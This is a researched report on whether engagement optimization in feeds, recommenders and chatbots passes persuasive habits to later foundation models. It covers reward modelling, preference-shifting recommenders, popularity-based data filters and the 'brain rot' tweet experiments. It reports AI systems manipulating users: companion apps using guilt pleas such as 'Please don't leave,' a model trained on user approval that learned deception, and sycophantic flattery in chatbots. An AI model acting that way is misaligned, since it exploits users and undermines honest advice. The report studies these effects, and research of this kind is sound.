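# Whether engagement-optimized commercial systems pass persuasive dispositions to later foundation models

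## What it would mean for a model to inherit a persuasive disposition

Engagement optimization means tuning a system to increase some measured user behavior, such as clicks, reactions, time spent or return visits. Social media feeds, video recommenders and advertising systems have worked this way for years, and some chatbots now do too. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, such as the model behind a chat assistant. Foundation models learn from text and feedback, and engagement-optimized products have helped produce both. Habits of flattery, persuasion or manipulation might therefore pass from commercial systems to later foundation models. Whether they do depends on how a model acquires habits and what counts as passing one on.

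### How a foundation model acquires its habits

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus, much of it from the web. After this stage, the model continues documents and has no settled habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, John McCain and several unrelated calendar facts.

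In supervised fine-tuning, the developer teaches the pretrained model to reply as an assistant by training it to imitate example responses. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the template, needed only about 10,000 examples for this. Imitation teaches the model particular answers, but little about which of two decent answers people would prefer. To teach that, the developer has annotators compare two responses to a prompt and pick one. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small layer added to output a number, to score responses so that the scores predict the annotators' picks.

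The link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model of choice. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it sets the probability of the observed choice at

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the whole set of comparisons. Only the gap between the scores matters: a gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of one means 73%, a gap of two 88%. The formula takes in which response won and nothing about why. If annotators lean toward the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers, flattery earns a positive score in just the way accuracy does.

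Preference training then pushes the model toward high-scoring responses while holding it near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$'s distribution over responses has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$'s. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, developers subtract the penalty $\beta(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ from the reward. A response that is much more likely under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ therefore needs a higher score to offset the penalty.

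The objective has an exact solution, in which $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This solution amplifies small biases in the reward. If a flattering answer scores 0.2 above a plain one and $\beta$ is 0.1, the solution multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by $e^2$, or about seven. Where the reward model scores two responses equally, their relative odds stay as they were in the starting model, so a habit from pretraining persists unless some reward works against it. Real training only approximates this solution, but it tends to have the same two effects.

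Training recipes have gained stages since 2022. Lambert describes preference training as one component among several, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Some developers now train a set of specialist models (more than ten, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra) and distill them into a single model. A habit can enter, weaken or disappear at each added stage.

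### Why engagement-optimized systems gain by changing their users

A recommender shows a user a list of items, records what the user does, and adjusts its later choices to get more of that behavior. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, a 2025 analysis of recommender systems, defines an engagement-based platform as one whose payoff is the sum of all its users' inferred ratings. The platform infers those ratings from watch time, views, likes and comments, which it can also use to sell advertising space. Advertising systems have the same structure but a different target, usually a predicted click or purchase.

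The system described so far doesn't need to influence anybody, but it gains an incentive to do so once users' tastes can change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x_t$, and model engagement as their product, $u_t^{\top} x_t$. A system can increase engagement by finding items that suit $u_t$. Over a longer period, it can also do so by shifting $u_t$ toward tastes that produce more engagement, either because the platform has more content to serve them or because they are stronger. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes another incentive, repeating the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a recommender predicts better if its users become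 easier to predict.

How far ahead a system optimizes affects how much it shifts users' preferences. In simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, a recommender trained on long-run engagement made the preferences of a varied group of users converge on a single point. A short-sighted recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree. On a score that penalized unwanted shifts, the long-run system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system trained to avoid such shifts. The simulated users followed an assumed law of preference change, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody had measured how much of this happens on real platforms.

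A system can also have an incentive to influence people but lack the data, training or capacity to act on it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use a causal diagram to identify such incentives, which require a path from the system's action to its reward through the person's state. They treat the spread of angry posts and clickbait, which platforms have had to deliberately demote, as some evidence that recommenders learn to exploit this path. They acknowledge that supply and demand among the people who post could explain part of that spread.

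The argument also applies to language models whenever a person's response supplies the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the general argument that training a model to maximize a signal creates an incentive to influence the signal's source by any available means. Paid annotators and ordinary users are both such sources, but users are more exposed to influence because they bring their own moods, plans and beliefs to the conversations they rate.

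### Telling a disposition from its neighbors

A persuasive disposition is a model's tendency to influence or please users when nobody has asked it to. A model that writes excellent advertisements for a marketing team has persuasive skill and is willing to use it on request, but that does not mean it has a persuasive disposition. It has one if it slips a pitch for a brand of pan into its answer when someone asks for a recipe.

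A model can score high on one of the three properties (skill, willingness on request, and the unrequested tendency) and low on another. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models and found that the tests barely agreed on which models were most persuasive. In one test, they told each model to argue for a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored low because it was often reluctant to do so, correcting the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it argued as told, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models.

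Much of the research on "propensity" to persuade is about a model's willingness to persuade when told to. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) usefully counts persuasion attempts whether or not they succeed, but its prompts give the model the goal of persuading. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a disposition. It reports Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 participants, in which one condition told the model to use manipulative tactics and a milder one left the means open but still gave it a covert goal. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether participants changed their minds, so the tendency to manipulate is distinct from skill at it with human participants too.

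*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring behavior that nobody requested. Its benchmark uses 969 opening messages to a chatbot, a third of them real messages from a public archive of ChatGPT conversations and the rest close rewrites. Another language model checks the replies for behaviors such as flattery (unsolicited praise), deference (going along with wrong or doubtful claims) and engagement hooks (tactics that prolong the conversation or encourage a return visit beyond what the user asked for). Across 26 models, flattery appeared in 54% of the checks for it. This figure doesn't show how often flattery occurs in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues selected messages that had already drawn such behavior from older models.

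Flattery and deference are forms of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Warmth is a matter of tone, so a friendly assistant that still corrects its user is warm without being sycophantic. Lambert illustrates the difference in tone with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one brisk and one sympathetic, that both recommend a practice run and some rest. However, training for warmth made models less reliable and more sycophantic in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), even though its instructions for producing warm answers called for empathy, reassurance and validation of feelings while preserving every factual detail.

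The definition of a persuasive disposition is loose enough to include the friendly assistant, because an unprompted correction is an attempt to change someone's mind. Most users would be glad of this disposition, so the term is best taken as neutral. The worry is that a model will inherit a tendency to put winning approval or further use ahead of accuracy, sound advice or the user's own wishes.

Manipulation is the most serious of those cases. It means influencing a person by deception or by exploiting a weakness, rather than by reasons the person could endorse. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning, from rational persuasion, which supplies facts and arguments for the person to weigh. They count manipulation as a harm even when it fails.

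One persuasive disposition a model could inherit is urging departing users to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps by having a language model play the user and say goodbye after a few exchanges. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app answered with a guilt appeal, a teaser about something the user would miss, or a similar tactic. One reply was "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." In follow-up experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages raised engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times, an effect explained by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

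The plea not to leave is unprompted, so it fits a persuasive disposition. It also fits manipulation as defined here, because it works through guilt and exploiting a weakness is enough. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. The plea itself is hardly covert, though the user doesn't see the commercial interest in keeping them there. Sycophancy fits badly, because a sycophantic assistant would agree that it was time to go. A test for agreement could therefore miss this behavior.

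De Freitas and colleagues audited apps, and an app combines a model with any instructions and character descriptions the company adds. A written instruction to keep people talking could lead a model to make the same plea even if it had no such tendency of its own. A successor model would not receive that instruction, but it could be trained on the transcripts.

Some researchers doubt that there is any general trait to inherit. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios, including bargaining, sales and committee work, and ranked them by how often they manipulated. Across five of the settings, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.055, close to zero, and the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. They conclude that models have no stable propensity to manipulate.

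That result should be taken seriously, with two reservations. With six models, a single rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.45 when there is no true relation, so the result for any one pair of tasks is weak evidence. The rankings also come from scenarios whose instructions permitted manipulation, so they again measure willingness. Rankings are more stable within ordinary chat, where Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between fifteen models' rankings on opening messages and on later turns of a conversation. It makes sense to ask about particular tendencies in particular settings, such as praising a user's plan or resisting a goodbye, and to distrust any claim that a model has become "more manipulative" across the board.

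### What inheritance requires

Discussions of this subject often merge the claim that training a model directly on engagement makes it persuasive with the claim that a later model picks up this tendency from an earlier system. Williams and colleagues tested a version of the first claim by training a small Meta model on simulated users' approval, and the model learned manipulation and deception. Even if direct training has this effect, a later model could be free of the tendency because its developer started again with fresh weights, different data and a different reward. Inheritance requires something that carries the tendency from the earlier system to the later model. It could happen even if no chatbot had ever trained on engagement, for example if the earlier system were a news feed and the text people wrote for that feed carried the tendency into the later model.

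Four conditions have to hold together before it is right to say that a later model inherited a disposition from engagement optimization.

The first condition for inheritance is exposure, meaning that a signal shaped by engagement reaches the later model's training. The signal might be text, ratings, a reward model's scores or a decision about which version to keep. Researchers could largely establish whether this happened from training records, but developers publish less and less of that information.

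The next condition is learning, which requires that the signal change what the model tends to do. Training on a corpus full of clickbait may only give a model the skill to write clickbait when a user wants it. Evidence for learning therefore has to come from the model's responses to requests that don't call for clickbait.

The change must then survive later training. The penalty term in preference training protects habits that the reward does not affect, but a reward that scores a habit down can remove it, and so can new examples. The rates that Huang and colleagues report suggest how quickly such habits can change. xAI's Grok 3 failed 67.3% of their checks, the worst result of any model, while Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%, the best. These results show that a company's later models need not share the faults of its earlier ones, but the totals include behaviors unrelated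 to persuasion, such as not disclosing being an AI, and outputs alone cannot show what xAI changed.

Difference is the hardest condition to establish. The change has to exceed what would have arisen without engagement optimization, and a good deal would have arisen anyway. Novels are full of manipulators, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out, and a model can learn to imitate them from pretraining text. Paid annotators with no stake in anyone's return visits may still prefer to hear that they are right. Finding sycophancy in a model is therefore no evidence, taken alone, of where it came from. If $d$ is the rate of some unrequested behavior, the quantity of interest is

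$$\Delta = d(\text{model with the engagement-shaped ingredient}) - d(\text{same model without it})$$

and measuring it cleanly means training twice. Academic groups can do that with small models. No company is likely to train a frontier model a second time to find out.

A persuasive disposition could pass to a later model by any of four routes. First, ranking systems promote posts that draw reactions, writers adapt to the ranking, and the resulting text ends up in pretraining corpora. Second, developers can turn user signals, such as a thumbs-up, a heart reaction or a return the next day, into the comparisons and rewards used in preference training. Third, a reward model or preference dataset built for one product can later shape another developer's model. Fourth, companies that are used to judging products by engagement may bring the same metrics, staff and launch rules to their foundation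 models. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 is the obvious case to examine for this last route.

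## How engagement ranking shapes web text and how that text enters training data

Engagement optimization can affect a model through web text only if ranking changes what people see or write and dataset builders then collect the result. Platforms show some posts more than others (selection), and writers learn what does well and produce more of it (adaptation). Selection on a feed has little direct effect on a plain crawl, because a web crawler finds pages by following links and copies them regardless of how many people have read them. It does have an effect when dataset builders use popularity to decide what to keep. Adaptation changes the text itself, so it can reach any crawl that covers the site.

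### What ranking shows more of

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured how Twitter's ranking selected tweets in February 2023. They had 806 users install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in each user's timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then rated each of these tweets, in random order, on the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see similar tweets. The chronological list already reflects the user's choice of accounts, so differences between the lists show what ranking adds.

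Twitter's ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (by 0.24). Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (by 0.06) but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by what users said they wanted, hostility fell, but almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side.

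Ranking also favors posts that have some response. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that the algorithm cut the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88%. They counted the likes weeks after publication, so some of those tweets may also have had no likes because few people saw them.

An audit of this kind compares posts that already exist. Milli and colleagues point out that if users had learned to write tweets that the algorithm ranks highly, those tweets would also appear in the chronological list, and the audit would understate the long-run effect.

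### What people learn to write

The publisher Upworthy routinely used clicks to adapt its headlines. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and Upworthy showed a few of the most promising to visitors at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these trials, covering 53,699 headlines and 205 million views. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%.

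Upworthy randomized which headline each reader saw, not the wording, so a headline with "awful" in it may differ from its rivals in other ways, such as how much it gives away. Robertson and colleagues could adjust only for features like length and complexity. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a separate analysis of Upworthy's trials, also found an advantage for negative emotion words, as well as for longer headlines and the pronoun "I". Even so, positive words were slightly more common than negative ones across the headlines Robertson and colleagues studied.

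Upworthy was also writing for Facebook's ranking system. *When curiosity gaps backfire* recounts an early success in which the founders retitled a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" as "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got" and drew 17 million views. Upworthy and other publishers widely adopted headlines that withhold the key fact, until Facebook changed its algorithm to show fewer of them. This historical account does not measure an effect, but it describes professional writers following a ranking rule and responding when it changed.

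Ordinary users get feedback through likes and shares. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users and trained a classifier to recognize moral outrage. A doubling of the likes and shares a user received for outrage on one day predicted 2–3% more outrage from that user the next day, after adjusting for how much the user tweeted and for feedback on other tweets. The effect was smaller for users with a longer history on the site, as one would expect if they had already done most of their learning.

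Those data cannot show that likes caused the outrage, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each. In each of 30 rounds on a simulated Twitter, participants chose to post either an outraged tweet or a neutral one. When outrage drew more likes, they chose it increasingly often. In the second experiment, participants who got more likes for neutral tweets learned to post those instead. People seem to learn to post whatever their audience rewards, and outrage spreads because audiences happen to reward it. The experiments probably overstate how easily people learn this, since participants had an incentive to collect likes and picked from ready-made tweets. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* supports the general mechanism with four large datasets and an experiment in which changing the rate of reward changed how quickly people posted.

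How much users adapt to a feed's language varies with the feed and with how they use it. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) compared users' language with the language of the feeds they followed. In every feed studied, users who reposted more had moved closer to the feed's style. In Blacksky, a community feed, users who wrote more of their own posts also moved closer, but in a news feed they moved further away.

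Writers can now use a language model for some of this work. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) examined nearly one million LinkedIn posts and found that an author's AI-assisted posts drew more engagement than the same author's other posts. Authors who increased their use of AI also posted more often and wrote longer posts. The data are observational, but they suggest that writers have an incentive to publish more model-written text, which later web crawls can collect.

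The pressures documented so far favor anger, bad news and withheld information, but not flattery. Posts address a crowd, whereas flattery is usually directed at one person, so engagement-ranked web text is not an obvious source of a chatbot's habit of praising its user's plans. It is a more plausible source of engagement hooks. When a companion app hints at something a departing user would miss, it withholds information in the same way as Upworthy's headlines.

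### Reddit votes as a guide to training text

The best-known case of a developer choosing training text by popularity is OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. OpenAI wanted cleaner pages than a general crawl provides but could not pay people to read millions of them, so it downloaded the page behind every outbound link in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3 (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). It then removed duplicates and Wikipedia articles, leaving about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which it called WebText. The GPT-2 paper treats the score as a sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

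Reddit users voted on links, so WebText consists of the articles and blog posts they shared, not their comments. OpenAI used WebText in two ways for GPT-3 in 2020. It trained the model directly on an enlarged version, which made up 22% of the training mix but only about 4% of the available tokens (words or pieces of words). It also used WebText among the examples of good writing for a classifier that filtered Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Reddit votes therefore influenced the selection even of pages that nobody on Reddit had linked to.

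### How a filter spreads a preference across a crawl

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe a filter of this kind step by step. To benchmark training data, they hold the model and training recipe fixed, vary the dataset, and compare the resulting models. They begin with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, discard spam and other junk with simple rules, and remove duplicates. They then use a classifier to select which of the remaining pages to keep.

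Li and colleagues train the classifier on 400,000 examples, half of them labeled good. Of the good examples, 100,000 come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. The rest come from r/explainlikeimfive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each thread, they join the question to its highest-scoring answer, choosing the longest if answers tie. They keep the pair only if the question's score is at least 0, the answer's score is at least 5 and the thread has at least 3 comments. The 200,000 examples labeled bad are random web pages.

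The classifier itself, built with a program called fastText, is very simple. It learns a weight $a_g$ for every word and every pair of adjacent words, and scores a document $d$ by averaging the weights:

$$s(d) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{|G(d)|}\sum_{g \in G(d)} a_g\right)$$

Here $G(d)$ is the list of words and word pairs in the document, and $\sigma$ is the same function that turned score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. A word pair gets a positive weight if it is more typical of the good examples than of random pages. Phrases such as "this means" or "think of" might have positive weights. Li and colleagues score every page in the pool and keep the top 10%. A page about gearbox repair can be kept because its wording resembles a popular answer about black holes, even though no one has voted on the page. Roughly 100,000 forum threads therefore influenced the selection of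 a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens.

It is easy to overstate what the votes contribute. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, an ideal classifier ranks pages by how much likelier they are among the good ones. For the forum half of the examples, the logarithm of that ratio splits in two:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{top}}(d)}{p_{\text{web}}(d)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{top}}(d)}{p_{\text{forum}}(d)} + \log\frac{p_{\text{forum}}(d)}{p_{\text{web}}(d)}$$

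Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish top-voted forum answers from random web pages, then used it to select pages. Its scores reflect both voters' preferences, which separate top-voted answers from other answers on the forum, and the forum's genre, which separates all its answers from the rest of the web. The genre effect would remain even if the answers had been picked at random. It is probably the larger of the two, since a forum answer looks more like others in its thread than like a shopping page. Training the same classifier on low-scoring answers instead, and comparing the pages each version keeps, would show how much the votes add.

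The benchmark results support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on pages chosen using different sets of good examples. Their main score averages accuracy on 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

| Examples labeled good | Score |
| --- | --- |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and r/explainlikeimfive | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
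| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

OpenWebText2, a public imitation of WebText built from links that Reddit users upvoted, performed worst, so upvotes cannot explain why the winning mixture worked. The question-and-answer format is a likelier reason. Ranking websites by incoming links didn't help either. In a smaller test, keeping the pages on the most central websites produced a worse model than not using the ranking.

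*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter narrows the retained text toward its question-and-answer examples and keeps so little code that models trained on the result are worse at programming. These findings show that a small set of examples can reshape a corpus. Because the study measured diversity and ability, it does not show whether the examples also pass on a persuasive tone.

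### How much of this text current models contain

Where developers have published their training data, the filter selected a large share of it. It selected 3.8 trillion of the 4.1 trillion tokens (93%) in the training pool for the largest model that Li and colleagues trained. The Allen Institute for AI used the same filtered dataset for about 95% of the main pretraining mix of OLMo 2, its open model of 2024. Nvidia combined the filter with two others to build Nemotron-CC, a corpus for its own models. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues still described the filter as widely used.

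These percentages measure how much text passed through the filter, not how much came from social media, which is far less, or how much was included because of a vote. Not every quality classifier depends on votes. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) lists Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models whose developers filtered with classifiers, but many such classifiers are trained on another model's ratings.

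Developers also get social media text through licensing contracts or by owning the platform. Reddit agreed to license its content to Google in February 2024, for a reported $60 million a year, and to OpenAI that May. xAI, the developer of Grok, acquired X (formerly Twitter) in 2025, and Meta has said that it trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts. A developer with this access can get votes and reactions along with the text, and can use the votes to build comparisons for preference training. No one outside the companies knows how much of any leading model's pretraining text comes from these sources. Li and colleagues observed in 2024 that even developers who release a model's weights describe its training data only coarsely, if at all.

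### What cleaning takes out

Much of the web's most engagement-driven text is removed before training, some of it when software extracts the main text from a page. Li and colleagues reproduce a Stack Exchange page about dashes whose raw text includes a sidebar of "Hot Network Questions", such as "How could we fake a moon landing now?" Their extraction tool keeps the question and answer and drops the sidebar. Across a sample of 900,000 pages, the text it extracted was on average half as long as the text in Common Crawl's own files.

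Deduplication removes another effect of popularity, the repeated copies of widely shared text. One common method breaks each page into overlapping five-token sequences and keeps only one of two pages if their shared sequences make up at least 80% of their combined set. A viral story that a thousand sites reprinted then counts about once. Different stories with the same style of headline all remain, however, so deduplication does not remove writing adapted to engagement ranking.

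Educational filters select pages by their content. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used web corpus, was filtered with a small classifier trained to imitate a Llama 3 model's ratings of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The usual cutoff is 3, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that the average page in a random sample of 100,000 scored 1.19. FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion in the corpus it came from. Gossip, outrage and teaser articles should score low, though a low educational score is only an indirect measure of clickbait.

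The protection is weaker against material that looks respectable, so a sales pitch in encyclopedic prose has a better chance of getting through than one that reads like an advertisement. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite the sampled pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of pages rose from a failing score to a passing one. Human raters judged 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of the model that such classifiers imitate.

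Heavy filtering also limits what small experiments can establish about commercial models. The "brain rot" experiment, for example, trained models directly on popular posts, many of which an educational filter would probably have removed.

### Whether a vote for a clear explanation counts

Li and colleagues tuned their filter to improve benchmark scores and used votes as a label for good answers. They did not tune it to raise clicks, votes or any other user behavior, so on a strict reading it is not engagement optimization. It can still meet the exposure condition, because Reddit ranks posts and comments partly by votes and its users write with votes in mind.

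How much this matters depends on what a vote expresses. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users of X with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), while posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them (−0.15). The users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies did not, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on individual behavior is thin, with 961 reactions from 149 people, but it fits the common experience of replying to things one dislikes. An upvote on an explanation resembles a like more than an angry reply, which is a reason to be less wary of votes than of other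 reactions.

One reason to distrust these votes is that people who need an explanation are badly placed to check it. A reader of r/explainlikeimfive may vote for an answer because it felt clear, and a confident simplification can feel clearer than a correct answer with qualifications. Paid annotators have the same weakness when they compare chatbot answers on unfamiliar subjects, so it is not specific to engagement. A minimum score of 5 is low for a large forum and removes ignored and unpopular answers without limiting the data to very popular ones, though taking only the top answer in each thread still gives voters some influence over style.

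Top-voted explanations could plausibly teach a model to explain things fluently and overconfidently, but they are unlikely to pass on clickbait or pleas for users not to leave. The Reddit votes used to select pages for WebText are closer to ordinary engagement, because a user could upvote a link for its headline without opening the page that OpenAI later trained on.

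## What training on high-engagement posts does to a model

Training a model directly on popular posts gives it a far larger dose of engagement-selected text than a filtered web crawl does, which makes any effect easier to see. The best-known experiment of this kind, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025), used tweets. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the mental dulling that people blame on trivial online content.

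### How the "brain rot" experiment worked

Xing and colleagues started with four models already trained as assistants: Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They drew on a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023 and measured each tweet's popularity as the sum of its likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and a popularity above 500, while control tweets had more than 100 tokens and a popularity of zero. Only 1.22 million tokens met the control criteria, so the researchers cut the junk set to the same size.

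Xing and colleagues first pretrained each model further (continual pretraining), with three passes over the tweets. They then instruction-tuned it on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, so that it would respond to questions properly again. They repeated the procedure with mixtures ranging from 0% junk (all control tweets) to 100% junk. For reference, they also tested each model without training it on any tweets.

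They tested reasoning with ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and told the models to think step by step. RULER tested whether a model could find and combine facts scattered through a long text. For safety, they used AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and had GPT-4o rate how harmful each reply was, so a higher score means a less safe model.

Llama's accuracy on the science questions fell as the share of junk in its training data rose, from 72.1% with no junk to 71.2% with 20% junk, 69.3% with 50%, 64.1% with 80% and 57.2% with 100%. A decline at every step is harder to attribute to chance than a single bad result. The RULER score fell from 89.7 to 71.0. Safety showed more of a threshold effect, as AdvBench risk stayed near 68 up to 20% junk, jumped to 89.0 at 50% and then hardly changed.

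The Qwen models lost less on the science questions, between 3.9 and 6.7 points when junk replaced the control tweets. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost about 5 points on the same questions without step-by-step prompting, but its baseline was a model given no tweets. The effect also depends on the size of each training update. When Xing and colleagues made the updates ten times smaller, Llama's gap between junk and control on RULER shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

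After junk training, 74.8% of Llama's wrong answers contained no reasoning, by GPT-4o-mini's classification, despite the instruction to think step by step. This looks more like a habit learned from the tweets than lost knowledge, since tweets usually state a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. Six rounds in which GPT-4o-mini pointed out the errors and asked for a new answer brought the rate of skipped reasoning close to that of the model that was not trained on tweets. Llama's own critiques did not fix the problem.

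The skipped reasoning matters more to the question of inheritance than the lower scores do, because it is a change in what the model does without being asked. The model acquired it from only 1.22 million tokens of text. A persuasive habit might transfer in the same way, but showing this would require separate evidence.

### How much of the effect comes from popularity

The junk tweets were both popular and short, but only popularity measures engagement. The two properties barely correlate in the Twitter data, so Xing and colleagues could study them separately. They trained on popular versus ignored tweets regardless of length, and on short versus long tweets regardless of popularity.

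Training Llama on posts chosen only for popularity lowered its science accuracy by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for posts chosen only for being short. On RULER, popular posts lowered its score by 13.7 points and short posts by 16.9. Popular posts raised AdvBench risk, a safety measure, by 6.4 points, and short posts raised it by 28.6. The paper's summary calls popularity the better indicator of brain rot, but this is true only of reasoning. Most of the harm to safety seems to come from short text, which a model could also encounter in many sources that aren't ranked by engagement.

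Popularity is also only a rough guide to how engaging a text is, since, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge, a badly written tweet can do well because its author is famous. They tried a different definition of junk, asking GPT-4o-mini to pick out tweets with clickbait, exaggerated claims or superficial content. These tweets are closer to what one would worry about passing on, but they did less damage than the popular ones. Llama's science accuracy fell from 76.6% to 67.7% when it trained on them alone, and recovered completely once a fifth of the text was high-quality tweets.

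The control tweets are also an unusual baseline. Long tweets that nobody liked, shared or answered make up a tiny part of Twitter, and 14% of those in the control set were exact duplicates, compared with 5% of the junk set. Some were probably automated posts. Comparing them with short viral tweets, the opposite extreme, makes an effect easier to find, but it is a poor way to judge how much engagement selection adds relative to an ordinary sample.

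Xing and colleagues ran two further controls that help with this, one using random tweets and the other using C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages. Both had the same number of tokens and the same instruction tuning. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Text in continual pretraining | Science accuracy | RULER | AdvBench risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
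| Long tweets with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Much of the harm from training Llama on short, popular tweets also appeared when it was trained on random tweets. Science accuracy fell by 20.0 points with the popular tweets and 10.4 with random ones, RULER scores fell by 22.9 and 17.5 points, and risk rose by 27.4 and 21.7 points. Choosing short, popular tweets over random ones therefore accounts for 9.6, 5.4 and 5.7 points of these changes. Ordinary web pages lowered science accuracy as much as random tweets did, so some of the loss comes from resuming pretraining on a finished assistant, whatever the text.

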